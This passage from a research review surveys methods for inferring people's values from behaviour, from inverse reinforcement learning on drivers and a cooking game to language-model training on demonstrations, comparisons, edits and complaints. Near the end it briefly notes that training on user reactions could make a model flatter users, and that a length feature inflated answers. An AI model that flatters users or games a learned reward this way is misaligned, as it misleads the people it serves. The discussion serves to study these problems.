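One remedy is to include the biases in the model. Evans and colleagues simulate agents who may have false beliefs and who discount hyperbolically, dividing the value of an outcome by 1 + k × delay. With k = 1 and the delay in days, such an agent prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days.

In their example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. After observing an agent eat doughnuts twice and visit the café once, the program assigns a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. A program that does not model temptation infers that the agent prefers doughnuts.

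That is a reasonable conclusion but a weak one, and it depends on the probability of random mistakes that the program started with. Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain routes like Alice's and Beth's, and explanations about temptation got the highest ratings. This shows that the program's inferences are somewhat like people's, but not that either are correct, since Alice and Beth have no real preferences to check against.

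The economic models that Rawat and Rust survey assume nearly the opposite, that each time the traveller takes the route through the city centre, she has a good reason that the observer cannot see. One study used this approach to predict that Denmark could make most of its citizens better off by cutting the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol. But the approach counts habit and weak will as preferences. It also gives wrong results if the hidden reasons systematically favour one route, as they would if the traveller's daughter went to school in the city centre.

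Three papers from May 2026 deal with narrower problems. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) considers doctors who give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the records omit blood pressure, a standard program infers that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes.

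Benac and colleagues' method first finds the reward function that best explains the recorded data. It then looks for the smallest adjustment to the reward for each patient that would make the doctors' actions look optimal. A large total adjustment suggests that the records lack something important. They tested the method on simulated navigation, a cancer simulator and intensive care data. The method can't recover the missing facts. It also can't test whether the doctors were close to optimal, because it assumes that they were.

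Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the assumption that demonstrators behave optimally. For each demonstrator, the researcher sets a limit ε on how far the behaviour can fall short of optimal. The feasible set then contains every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. They prove that with varied enough demonstrators, this method can come close to identifying the rewards under which the best policy is optimal, even if nobody demonstrated that policy.

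In the running example, a driver who always takes the highway and loses at most ε by it must have

w ≤ (0.8 + ε) ÷ 1.1

With ε = 0, w is at most 0.73. With ε = 0.1 the limit rises to 0.82, and with ε = 0.3 every w is possible, so her trips give no information about w. If the researcher sets ε too small, the method may exclude her true weights. The researcher probably cannot choose ε well without already knowing roughly what she values. Pooling data from different drivers can't solve this, because Kim and colleagues assume that all demonstrators share the same reward function.

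Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare two models of people who are still learning. In one, the learner only has to do nearly as well as the best policy on average in the long run. An observer can do almost as well by predicting that the learner's latest action in each state is the best one. But no method is guaranteed to work out how much better the best action is than the others, because the learner may stop trying the others.

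The other kind of learner follows the noisy choice model, and its reward estimates gradually become accurate. The observer can recover the scores themselves, up to a constant, from how often the learner takes each action. This assumes that β is known and that experience teaches people what they need to know. The second assumption can fail, since a driver quickly learns how long a route takes but may never learn how much fuel it uses.

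The driver's trips to the city centre may be lapses, informed decisions or experiments. Each of these methods assumes one of the three, so they can't all be right about the same driver. To choose a method, a researcher needs information about her that isn't in the record of her trips.

### Learning only from the right behaviour

If only some behaviour reflects people's values, a researcher might try to learn from that part alone. But selecting it by its results would be circular. Suppose the researcher considers the traveller's days in the city centre lapses and deletes them. The traveller then appears to take the highway every day, and the inferred weights mostly reflect the researcher's opinion.

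Selecting observations by their circumstances is less circular. A researcher could keep only the trips on which a driver knew both routes well, had time to think and had no bonus to earn. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so a platform would learn more about users' values from whether they return than from how long they stay. Beth's detour is similarly revealing, because people don't often go out of their way to avoid something they are glad to have chosen.

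One check requires a grounding of the values but not their weights. If a driver often takes a route that is slower and uses more fuel than another available route, no positive weights can explain her choices, so something other than the listed values must be affecting them. Passing this check is only weak evidence that people act on their values. The traveller who drives through the city centre out of habit would pass, because that route is at least faster.

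Selecting by circumstances also assumes that considered choices express people's values better than impulsive ones. That seems right for eating crisps or smoking, but it is less clear for someone who stops on impulse to help a stranger and might have driven on if they had thought about it first.

Using only the trips that qualify also leaves much less data. If one trip in ten qualifies, estimating w to within 0.1 takes about 3,400 trips instead of 340, or almost seven years of commuting. Somebody also has to record the circumstances of each trip, which costs money and intrudes further on the driver's privacy. Asking the driver which of her trips she stands by would be far quicker, but it would bring back the queries that learning from behaviour is meant to replace.

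## Tests with groups of people and simulated societies

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested their 2026 method only on simulated agents. In *Culturally-attuned AI* (2025), Oliveira, Li and colleagues came closer to a test on real people. They asked whether a program could observe members of a cultural group in a video game and learn how much the group cares about helping others.

### A cooking game with two cultural groups

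The researchers recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino. Earlier research had found Latino Americans more collectivist on average, so the researchers expected the Latino participants to share more. The participants played a simplified version of Overcooked, a commercial game about cooking under time pressure. Two cooks work in separate kitchens, and each earns 10 points for every onion soup delivered within 60 seconds. One cook has onions close to the stove, while the other has to walk much further for them. The cook with the easier kitchen can leave onions for the other on a counter between the kitchens, but loses time by doing so.

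Participants didn't know that the other cook was a program. In the first round, the program had the harder kitchen and called for help whenever it passed the shared counter empty-handed. Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The difference is statistically significant but small compared with the variation within each group (standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21). The published test statistic implies that group membership accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in sharing.

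Oliveira and colleagues then trained one program on each group's first-round play, using maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning with a neural network in place of fixed weights. The data were 2,958 short traces, each starting when a player picked up an onion and ending when the player put it in the pot or on the shared counter. For comparison, they trained one program only on traces that ended in sharing and another only on traces that didn't.

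The program trained on Latino players learned a reward of 0.27 for the other cook having an onion, on a scale where onions in the player's own pot are worth 1. The program trained on White players learned a reward of 0.08, and the two comparison programs had rewards of 1 and 0. In six new kitchen layouts, the rewards learned from Latino players still favoured sharing more than those learned from White players.

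The researchers also applied the learned rewards to a different task. At each of 100 steps, a program either keeps its money or gives one unit to a poorer agent. Both agents have running expenses, and the program receives a penalty if it runs out of money. They replaced the feature "other agent has onion" with "other agent has the resource" by hand and kept the learned values. The program with the Latino group's rewards donated more often.

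This result was almost inevitable, because a program that gets a reward of 0.27 whenever the other agent has money has more reason to donate than one that gets 0.08. No people played the donation game, so nobody knows whether the Latino participants would have given more. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that human data might contradict the programs' behaviour. They cite a study in which Maasai men in East Africa played a trust game differently when the instructions referred to a local gift-giving tradition. The donation test shows that a program can reuse a learned reward in a new setting, but it doesn't show that the reward still describes the people it was learned from.

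The study's recordings also differ greatly from the cheap ones in the conjecture, because the researchers paid participants to play. Two-thirds came from the recruitment platform Prolific and received $2 for about ten minutes. At that rate each trace cost about 20 cents, almost the same as a simple preference query at the wage the Mechanical Turk study intended. The pay was a flat fee, so players who shared lost points but no money, which may have exaggerated the difference between the groups.

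The learned rewards are group averages for a single value. Each player supplied about ten traces, probably too few to learn individual weights. The group averages may also reflect gender as well as culture. Men shared more than women, and this difference was twice as large as the one between the cultural groups. Men made up 48 percent of the Latino participants but only 22 percent of the White participants. Latino participants still shared more after the researchers controlled for gender, but the programs learned from the unadjusted traces.

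In an article about the study from the University of Washington, senior author Rajesh Rao suggests that a company could tune a model to a culture's values before deploying it in that culture. If group membership explains only 4 percent of the variation, such a model would misjudge many individuals.

### Why pooled records can fit nobody

When people have opposite value systems, pooling their records can produce weights that describe none of them. Suppose a hurried driver gives efficiency a weight of 0.9 and sustainability 0.1, and a thrifty driver has the reverse. They choose among three routes with invented scores:

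| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Hurried driver | Thrifty driver | Weights of 0.5 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | −1.0 | −3.0 | −1.2 | −2.8 | −2.0 |
| Economical | −3.0 | −1.0 | −2.8 | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| Middle | −1.8 | −1.8 | −1.8 | −1.8 | −1.8 |

The hurried driver always takes the fast route, and the thrifty driver always takes the economical one. If a researcher pools equal numbers of their trips and fits one set of weights that sum to 1, each value gets a weight of 0.5 because the data are symmetrical. The middle route is best under those weights. With β = 1, the fitted model predicts that route on 38 percent of trips, although neither driver has ever taken it. An app that recommended it would leave each driver 0.6 worse off than on their usual route.

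Recording more trips wouldn't help, because the pooled trips look exactly like those of one driver who switches between two routes at random. You would need to know who drove each trip to see that each driver is perfectly consistent.

The averages from the cooking game may hide a similar mixture. An average reward of 0.27 could come from a group in which everyone shares occasionally, or from one in which a minority shares constantly and the rest never do. The standard deviations exceed the averages, which suggests that some players shared far more than others.

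### Several value systems for one society

Instead of pooling everybody's data, a program can learn several value systems and assign each person to one of them. In their 2025 paper, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues evaluate such a description of a society with three measures, each between 0 and 1:

- Coherence is how often the shared grounding agrees with people's own judgements of which option serves a value better, averaged over people and values.
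- Representativeness is how often the value system assigned to a person predicts that person's overall choices, averaged over people.
- Conciseness is how often the two most similar value systems disagree about which option is better.

Adding value systems tends to raise representativeness, and in the extreme everybody could have their own. Conciseness discourages this, because two nearly identical value systems bring it close to 0. The researchers combine the two in a version of the Dunn index, a measure of how well separated clusters are:

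index = conciseness ÷ (1 − representativeness)

They look for the highest index among solutions with the best possible coherence. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It assigns each person to the value system that best predicts their choices.
2. It adjusts the weights of each value system to fit the people assigned to it, and pushes the most similar value systems apart. It adjusts the grounding at the same time, with a penalty that grows if coherence falls below the best level so far.
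3. It repeats these steps, occasionally adding or removing a value system or moving people at random to avoid getting stuck on a poor solution.

The algorithm learns the grounding and the weights together because people say only which option is better, not by how much. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues show why this matters with an example in which options 1, 2 and 3 score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.3, 0.3) on two values. A person with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 prefers option 1 to option 2, and option 2 to option 3. If option 3 instead scores (0.3, 0.7), the order on each value stays the same, so coherence doesn't change, but no weights can reproduce the person's ranking. Preferring option 1 to option 2 requires a larger weight on the first value, while preferring option 2 to option 3 requires a larger weight on the second.

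### Results for train travellers and simulated agents

The 2025 paper applied the algorithm to the Swiss train choices, with time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort as the values. A single value system for all 388 travellers predicted 80.7 percent of their choices, two predicted 81.5 percent, and three predicted 84.5 percent. Two value systems gave the best index, but the researchers preferred three because the gain in representativeness was clearer. The table shows averages over ten runs.

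| Travellers | Largest weight | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 262 | Comfort, 0.92 | 86.5% |
| 88 | Time efficiency, 0.70 | 79.7% |
| 38 | Cost efficiency, 0.89 | 81.6% |

Going from one value system to three gains about a third of a choice per traveller, out of nine choices. Some gain would be likely even if all the travellers had the same values, because the algorithm gives each person whichever value system best fits their few answers. Trip purpose is better evidence that the groups are real, because the algorithm never received that information. Business travellers made up 23 percent of the time group but 9 percent of the whole sample, and shoppers 16 percent of the cost group but 8 percent of the sample.

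Coherence was perfect, but this doesn't show that the travellers agreed about what the values mean, because the researchers generated the judgements about each value from the route data instead of asking the travellers. They counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. In 28 percent of cases neither route was better on both counts, and the algorithm could rank either one as more comfortable. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that it used this leeway to fit the choices when it learned a single value system, which put practically all the weight on comfort. The learned measure of comfort may therefore partly reflect whatever helps to predict the choices.

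The researchers also trained a network that did not use the named values and learned one scoring function for everybody. It fitted 96.4 percent of the choices, though some of this may be memorisation, since the network had about 2,700 adjustable parameters for 3,492 choices. The researchers conclude that the travellers' preferences are more complex than a weighted sum of easily understood values. If they are right, some of the apparent differences between the three groups may come from the limits of the weighted sum rather than from differences between people.

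Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues extended the method to sequences of actions in their later paper on societies. They simulated 15 agents with five value systems in Firefighters and 28 agents with 14 value systems in a driving task. The table compares their new algorithm, which collects additional answers while it learns, with their 2025 method and with an earlier algorithm that learns several objectives from comparisons without identifying groups.

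| | 2025 method | Earlier algorithm | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representativeness, Firefighters | 0.915 | 0.922 | 0.968 |
| Conciseness, Firefighters | 0.163 | 0.067 | 0.049 |
| Representativeness, driving | 0.771 | 0.890 | 0.908 |
| Conciseness, driving | 0.051 | 0.031 | 0.044 |

The new algorithm represented the agents best in both settings. In Firefighters, its error rate was less than half the earlier algorithm's, and it used four or five value systems, close to the true number. However, the two most similar value systems differed on only about 5 percent of comparisons, and in some runs different value systems led to the same behaviour.

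The new algorithm also needs a very large number of answers. With the published settings for Firefighters, it asks each of 11 agents about 300 pairs of trajectories every 500 steps, for 200,000 steps. That makes 1.32 million pairs, and the agents judge each pair overall and on both values. At the speed of the painting comparisons, 15 real people would need almost 800 hours each. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say real applications will need fewer queries.

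### Using recorded behaviour instead

Both studies of societies learn from stated comparisons and not from observed behaviour, so neither tests whether recorded behaviour would reveal the same groups.

Grouping doesn't depend on queries, though. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Babes and colleagues combined a similar two-step procedure with inverse reinforcement learning in 2011, grouping trajectories by the reward function that explains them. Their method requires the number of groups in advance. Choi and Kim removed this requirement in 2012. In *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* (2017), Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu developed another method of this kind and tested it on a grid world and simulated robot cars.

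To learn value systems from observed behaviour, a researcher could assign each person to the group whose weights make their recorded trips most probable, then refit each group's weights to its members' trips. The researcher would have to keep each person's trips together, because sorting trips one by one could put a driver's usual choices in one group and her lapses in another.

Grouping drivers could greatly reduce the number of trips needed per person. Suppose a researcher knows that every driver has a weight on efficiency of either 0.1 or 0.9. On the original two routes, with β = 1, drivers with a weight of 0.1 take the highway on 67 percent of days, and drivers with a weight of 0.9 take it on 45 percent. About 56 trips are enough to assign a driver to the correct group 95 percent of the time, compared with 340 to estimate an unknown weight to within 0.1. But this reduction depends on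 drivers actually having one of the two weights. A driver with a weight of 0.5 would still be put in one of the groups, and the estimate would be wrong by 0.4.

Recorded behaviour would also make the groups harder to interpret. Drivers who face the same toll or road closure make similar choices, so the algorithm might group people by their circumstances instead of their values. Representativeness would need a new definition, because a recorded trip doesn't answer a question comparing two options. A researcher could check how often the weights rank the person's actual route first, though this wouldn't test the ranking of the other routes.

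Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, applied a similar approach to real behaviour. Students using a program that teaches probability chose whether to solve the next problem themselves, study a worked example or solve it together with the program. From 53 demonstrations, the method grouped students by their hidden reward functions and learned a policy for each group. It predicted students' decisions better than methods that assume a single reward function and two reinforcement learning programs trained on 1,819 and 2,716 records.

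This suggests that grouping can work with fairly little real data. However, Islam selected the 53 demonstrations for their good learning outcomes, and most recordings of behaviour could not be selected this way. The method also produces a policy for each group rather than weights on named values, so it doesn't show what the students in a group care about.

### When people disagree about what a value means

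Like the 2026 method, the studies of societies assume a shared grounding. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues argue that people in many fields, such as medicine, nearly agree on what the relevant values mean, and that comparing people's value systems requires a common grounding. They accept that this assumption may fail in multicultural societies. Their experiments don't test the assumption, because all the simulated agents shared one grounding and the researchers wrote the rules for the Swiss data themselves.

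Suppose half of the Swiss travellers take comfort to mean few changes and the other half take it to mean frequent trains, and these meanings conflict in all the cases that the researchers left open, which are 28 percent of the total. Any shared grounding would then contradict half of the travellers in those cases, so coherence for comfort couldn't exceed 0.86. A low score would at least reveal the disagreement, provided the travellers themselves judged which routes were more comfortable.

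Behaviour alone may not reveal what a person means by a value such as comfort. If a program equates comfort with frequent trains, a traveller who picks a route with few changes but infrequent trains will seem to care little about comfort, even if they chose it because they find changing trains uncomfortable.

As future work, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest learning a separate grounding for each agent. This would avoid the mistake, but people's weights would no longer be directly comparable, because a weight of 0.9 on comfort would mean different things for different people. Each person would also have to answer enough questions to learn their grounding, and collecting these answers is already the most demanding part of the method. Learning a separate grounding for each group of people who understand the values similarly might be more practical.

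### Weights that depend on the situation

People may also weigh the same values differently in different situations, so the pooling problem can arise within one person's record. A driver who wants to save time on workdays and money at weekends could produce the same mix of trips as the two drivers in the example. A system that fitted a single set of weights to her trips would then recommend the middle route, which she never takes.

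The Swiss data are consistent with this kind of change. Business travellers were more likely to be in the time group and shoppers in the cost group. But each traveller's nine answers were all about one trip purpose, so we can't tell whether the two groups are different kinds of people or whether the same person would put time first on a business trip and cost first on a shopping trip.

The cooking game gives more direct evidence. In the second round, participants had the harder kitchen, and the program helped a randomly chosen half of them. Those it helped shared about twice as many onions per soup in the third round as in the first, while the others shared about as many as before. A reward function learned from the first round would therefore underestimate how much people share after being helped. The difference between the cultural groups was statistically significant only in the first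 round.

In *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems* (2025), Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt propose keeping the weighted sum but letting the weights change under human-readable conditions, such as entering a densely populated area. They outline a representation for such value systems and a model for learning them from examples. It is still unclear whether a program can work out from observation where one context ends and another begins.

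Another method in Islam's dissertation divides each record into stretches and allows the reward function to change between them. It predicted decisions better than methods with a fixed reward function, for students and in three sets of hospital data. But better predictions don't show that anyone's values changed, since a student might also choose differently because they are tired.

Learning separate weights for each situation takes more data, because only some of a driver's trips apply to each set. Dividing the trips into too many situations also makes the weights meaningless, because if every trip were its own situation, some set of weights would fit almost any choice. A researcher can guard against this by defining the situations before looking at the trips, then testing the weights on trips that weren't used to learn them.

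## Demonstrations and preference labels in training language models

Developers of language models collect both demonstrations and answers to preference queries, and a demonstration often costs more. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is the policy, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action and the finished reply is the trajectory. A demonstration is therefore a reply that a person has to write well. To answer a preference query, a person only has to read two of the model's replies and pick the better one.

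### Why developers turned to comparisons

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained a model to answer questions by searching the web. Workers took about 15 minutes to produce a demonstration, which involved searching, collecting quotations and writing an answer. They took about 10 minutes to compare two answers, which involved checking both against their references. The workers were paid by the hour, so at equal wages a demonstration cost about 1.5 times as much as a comparison. The team collected 6,209 demonstrations and 21,548 comparisons.

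The difference in price can be even smaller. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) cites earlier estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a written example and $0.67 for a comparison, so a written example may cost less than a comparison.

Quality was at least as important as cost. For its language model *Llama 2* (2023), Meta stopped after collecting 27,540 written examples but collected 1,418,091 comparisons, about 50 times as many. When its researchers checked 180 written examples against the model's own answers, the model's were often just as good. They argue that a model trained to copy people also copies their worst answers and can't write better than the best of them. But people can recognise an answer that is better than any they could write. Nakano and colleagues' results support this. Their best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that scored highest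 on a reward function learned from comparisons. People preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56 percent of the time.

Demonstrations are still useful at the start. Raghavendra and colleagues trained models more than 1,000 times on different mixtures of demonstrations (written answers) and comparisons. With fewer than 1,000 examples in total, using only demonstrations worked best. With more, a larger share of comparisons usually gave better results. On three of their four tasks, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked as well as training on 20,000, three-quarters of them demonstrations. Training on comparisons alone worked badly, especially in mathematics, where the model first had to learn to write out its reasoning. Jeon and colleagues also found that using demonstrations first and comparisons later worked best in their grid worlds.

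All of these written answers are requested demonstrations, so their cost doesn't count against the conjecture about recorded behaviour.

### Turning a few texts into many comparisons

A person's own text can also replace preference labels if we assume that the person prefers it to anything the model would write. A program can then produce as many comparisons as needed by generating answers from the model and marking each one as worse than the person's text.

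Two methods from 2024 train a model on comparisons between a person's text and the model's own draft. Both use a loss function like that of direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't require learning a separate reward function first. Each text's score is a constant α times the log of the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under a fixed reference model. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between the two scores into the probability that the person prefers their own text. Suppose α is 1 and training has doubled the probability of the person's text and halved that of the draft. The scores then differ by log 4, which gives a probability of 80 percent, and further training increases it.

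Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, designed their method, DITTO, for a single user with fewer than ten texts:

1. Briefly train the model to imitate the user's texts.
2. Have the model write several answers to each of the same prompts.
3. Rank the user's texts above the current model's answers, and those above the answers of earlier versions.
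4. Train on comparisons drawn from this ranking. In 70 percent of them the user's text beats a current answer, in 20 percent it beats an older answer, and in 10 percent a newer answer beats an older one.
5. Generate new answers and repeat.

Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on seven emails, blog posts or news articles from each of 20 authors, with GPT-4 judging which output sounded more like the author. They also ran a study in which 16 people each supplied four emails and judged the results themselves. The table shows how often each method beat the others.

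| Method | 20 authors | 16 users |
|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 77% | 69% |
| Imitation of the same texts | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4 with the texts in its prompt | 59% | 52% |
| GPT-4 with instructions written by the user | not tested | 47% |
| GPT-4 with the task only | 26% | 27% |

The users' instructions worked less well than their examples, even though many users were doctoral students who knew how to write prompts. This supports the idea that people can show what they want better than they can describe it.

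For individual users, demonstrations may also take less of their time than preference judgements. The evidence comes from one person, a researcher who wrote four emails and judged 500 pairs of the model's answers. Training on the 500 judgements worked less well than DITTO did with the four emails, even when the model had first learned to imitate those emails. At a minute per pair, the judgements would take more than eight hours. Shaikh and colleagues explain that neither answer in a pair was close to what the user wanted, so choosing between them conveyed little.

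*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to large datasets. In each round of its method, SPIN, the model answers prompts from a dataset and then learns to prefer the dataset's answers to its own. The improved model writes the answers for the next round. With 50,000 prompts, SPIN raised a model's average score on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2. After one round, the model roughly matched one trained on 62,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, and after two rounds it scored higher.

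Chen and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, each round changes the probability of an answer according to

new probability ∝ old probability × (probability in the dataset ÷ old probability)^(1/λ)

where a larger λ means smaller steps. Suppose the dataset's authors give answer A 80 percent of the time and answer B 20 percent, while the model gives each half the time. With λ = 2, the model's share of A rises to 67 percent after one round, 74 percent after two and 77 percent after three. It approaches 80 percent but never passes it, so SPIN can't go beyond the quality of its examples. Chen and colleagues describe those examples as human answers, but the dataset they used consists of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models.

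### Inferring a reward from written answers

DITTO and SPIN change the model without producing a reward function that can be inspected. In *Inverse-RLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) infer a reward function from demonstrations. Much like Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, they argue that demonstrations are readily available in many applications, such as doctors' prescriptions in medical records or conversations between customers and support staff.

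The usual approach is to train a classifier to distinguish demonstrations from the model's answers. If D is the probability the classifier gives that an answer is a demonstration, the reward is

reward = log D − log(1 − D)

The danger is that the classifier learns to recognise the author. If the demonstrators favour certain verbs or layouts, an answer can earn a high reward by copying those habits without being any better. Sun and van der Schaar avoid this as follows:

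1. Train the model to imitate the demonstrations.
2. Collect answers from the model before and after this training.
3. Train the classifier to tell the two sets apart, and use it as the reward function.
4. Have the trained model write several answers to each new prompt, and keep the one with the highest reward.

Both sets come from versions of one model, so they differ mainly in what the model learned from the demonstrations. GPT-4 judged answers chosen using this reward against those chosen using a reward learned from preference data. Answers chosen using the reward from demonstrations won 42 percent of the time and lost 23 percent on harmlessness, and won 32 percent and lost 38 percent on helpfulness. The demonstrations therefore replaced preference labels quite successfully, but GPT-4 wrote about 68,000 of them for the experiment, and they weren't recordings of doctors or support staff.

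*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) applies this approach to reasoning, with a critic that learns to distinguish experts' answers from the model's while the model learns to write expert-like ones. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains why learning a reward should generalise better than imitation. A model trained only to imitate has no examples of how an expert would continue from the model's mistakes, so one error can lead to more. In the worst case, the total loss grows with the square of the task's length.

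*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) comes closest to value system learning. Its method, PARED, restricts the classifier to eight features of an answer: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, the share of the text on various topics, and length. PARED learns one set of weights for an adult audience and another for a child audience, each covering the features, their squares and their products. A single model then learns to write for both audiences.

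The experiment used 4,000 demonstrations. The table shows how often each method beat the original model, as judged by another language model and excluding ties.

| Training method | Without imitation first | After imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | – | 79.0% |
| DPO, demonstrations against the model's answers | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Reward with equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness | 72.4% | 73.8% |
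| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

The second row is a recent test of the idea behind DITTO and SPIN, though with a fixed set of the model's answers. It worked only after imitation, which is also where both methods start. The last two rows suggest that learning the weights can be better than setting them equal, but with a different model, equal weights reached 75.9 percent after imitation and PARED only 61.8 percent.

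PARED's weights also show how a feature that is not a value can distort a reward. The classifier had learned that demonstrations tended to be longer than the original model's answers. When Wiliński and colleagues kept the reward fixed during training, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The researchers could trace the problem to length because the weights were visible. Refitting the classifier as the model changed kept answers to about 648 tokens.

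Even without such shortcuts, a classifier's weights differ from the demonstrators' value weights. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the demonstrators follow the noisy choice model with β = 1 and weights of 2 on helpfulness and 3 on harmlessness, and that the model already writes as if its weights were 1 and 3. For a given prompt, the log odds that an answer is a demonstration equal its total score under the demonstrators' weights minus its total score under the model's, plus a constant. The classifier therefore learns a weight of 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness. Harmlessness gets 0, even though it matters most to the demonstrators, because the model already gives it the same weight as they do. To recover the demonstrators' weights, a researcher would have to add back the weights implied by the model's answers.

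### Edits and follow-up messages

The closest equivalent to recorded trips is what people do when they use a language model for their own purposes. They correct its drafts, complain about its answers or ask again in different words.

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) studies logs that contain a request, the model's response and any changes the user made. A developer can train the model to imitate the edited text, or treat the edited text as preferred to the original. An edit is therefore both a demonstration and a comparison, and users make edits without being asked for their preferences. Unlike the record of a trip, the log also contains the rejected option, which is the model's original response.

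However, the people whose edits were logged may want different things from the people who later use the model. Training on everyone's edits together could produce a compromise that suits nobody, as happened with the hurried and thrifty drivers.

Follow-up messages take more interpretation. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model answers yes but adds a few more words, and the user complains. The method uses the complaint in three steps:

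1. Compute how probable each token of the answer was, given the original request.
2. Compute the probabilities again, this time with the complaint included in what the model reads.
3. Make tokens more likely if the complaint raised their probability, and less likely if it lowered it.

The signal for each token is the log of its probability with the complaint minus the log of its probability without it. Suppose the complaint raises the probability of "yes" from 0.50 to 0.55 and lowers that of the next word from 0.60 to 0.03. The signals are about +0.1 and −3.0, so training mostly discourages the extra words and has little effect on the correct answer. The method needs no labels, but it depends on the model understanding the complaint, and training will reinforce any misreading.

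*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) first has a language model sort users' follow-up messages into new requests, repeated requests with feedback, repeated requests without feedback, and praise. The most successful variant rewrote answers in line with users' feedback and also used a description of each user inferred from their messages. Its win rate was 60.3 percent on the first answers in a conversation, 52.6 percent on later answers and 54.9 percent overall. Two equally good models would each win about half the time, so the overall gain is modest.

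These four categories also show why the signal is noisy. The developer learns what was wrong only when a user repeats a request with feedback. A user who moves on to a new request may be satisfied or have given up, and one who repeats a request may have worded it badly the first time.

Paid comparisons are noisy too. The workers who judged answers for Nakano and colleagues agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, each was right about 84 percent of the time, which gives roughly 0.36 bits per comparison when both answers are equally likely to be better. If a follow-up message points in the right direction 60 percent of the time (an invented figure), it gives about 0.03 bits, so a developer would need 12 or 13 messages to replace one paid comparison. A company with millions of conversations could easily collect that many.

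Collecting more messages won't remove systematic errors, though. People who complain may want different things from people who don't, and users may praise an answer because it flatters them. As with clicks, training on these reactions could make the model more pleasing without making it more useful.

### Values, style and skill

These methods mostly learn style or skill. The complaint about the yes-or-no question is about following instructions. SPIN's benchmarks test abilities such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. In the DITTO study, the clearest differences in wording were stock phrases that GPT-4 used more often, such as hoping that a message "finds you well". A user who deletes that phrase probably just dislikes it.

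A single edit can also have several explanations. Someone who removes a warning from a draft email may think the warning is false, the reader already knows it, it sounds patronising, or the email is too long. Only some of these reasons concern values, but the log contains the same deletion in every case.

DITTO, SPIN and the methods for edits and follow-ups described above don't produce explicit value weights. They change the model's behaviour, or at most add a written description of the user. PARED does produce explicit weights, but GPT-5.1 wrote its demonstrations. The weights therefore describe how GPT-5.1 differs from another model when asked to write for adults or children, rather than the values of any real adult or child.

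Edits could in principle reveal such weights if somebody scored both versions on each value. Suppose a user makes an email to a colleague blunter, which raises its score on frankness by 0.3 and lowers its score on kindness by 0.2. Let w be the weight on frankness and 1 − w the weight on kindness. If the user edits only when the improvement is worth the effort, then

0.3w − 0.2(1 − w) ≥ effort

If editing takes no effort, w must be at least 0.4. If the effort counts for 0.05 points, w must be at least 0.5. We can infer that a user who leaves the draft alone has a w of at most 0.5 only if they read it carefully and thought of the blunter version.

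With enough edits from one person, a researcher could fit the weights as they would for a driver's trips. The model would need separate terms for length, wording and factual errors, since a dislike of long emails could otherwise look like a love of frankness. It would also need a grounding for frankness and kindness, which instruments can't measure as they can time and fuel.
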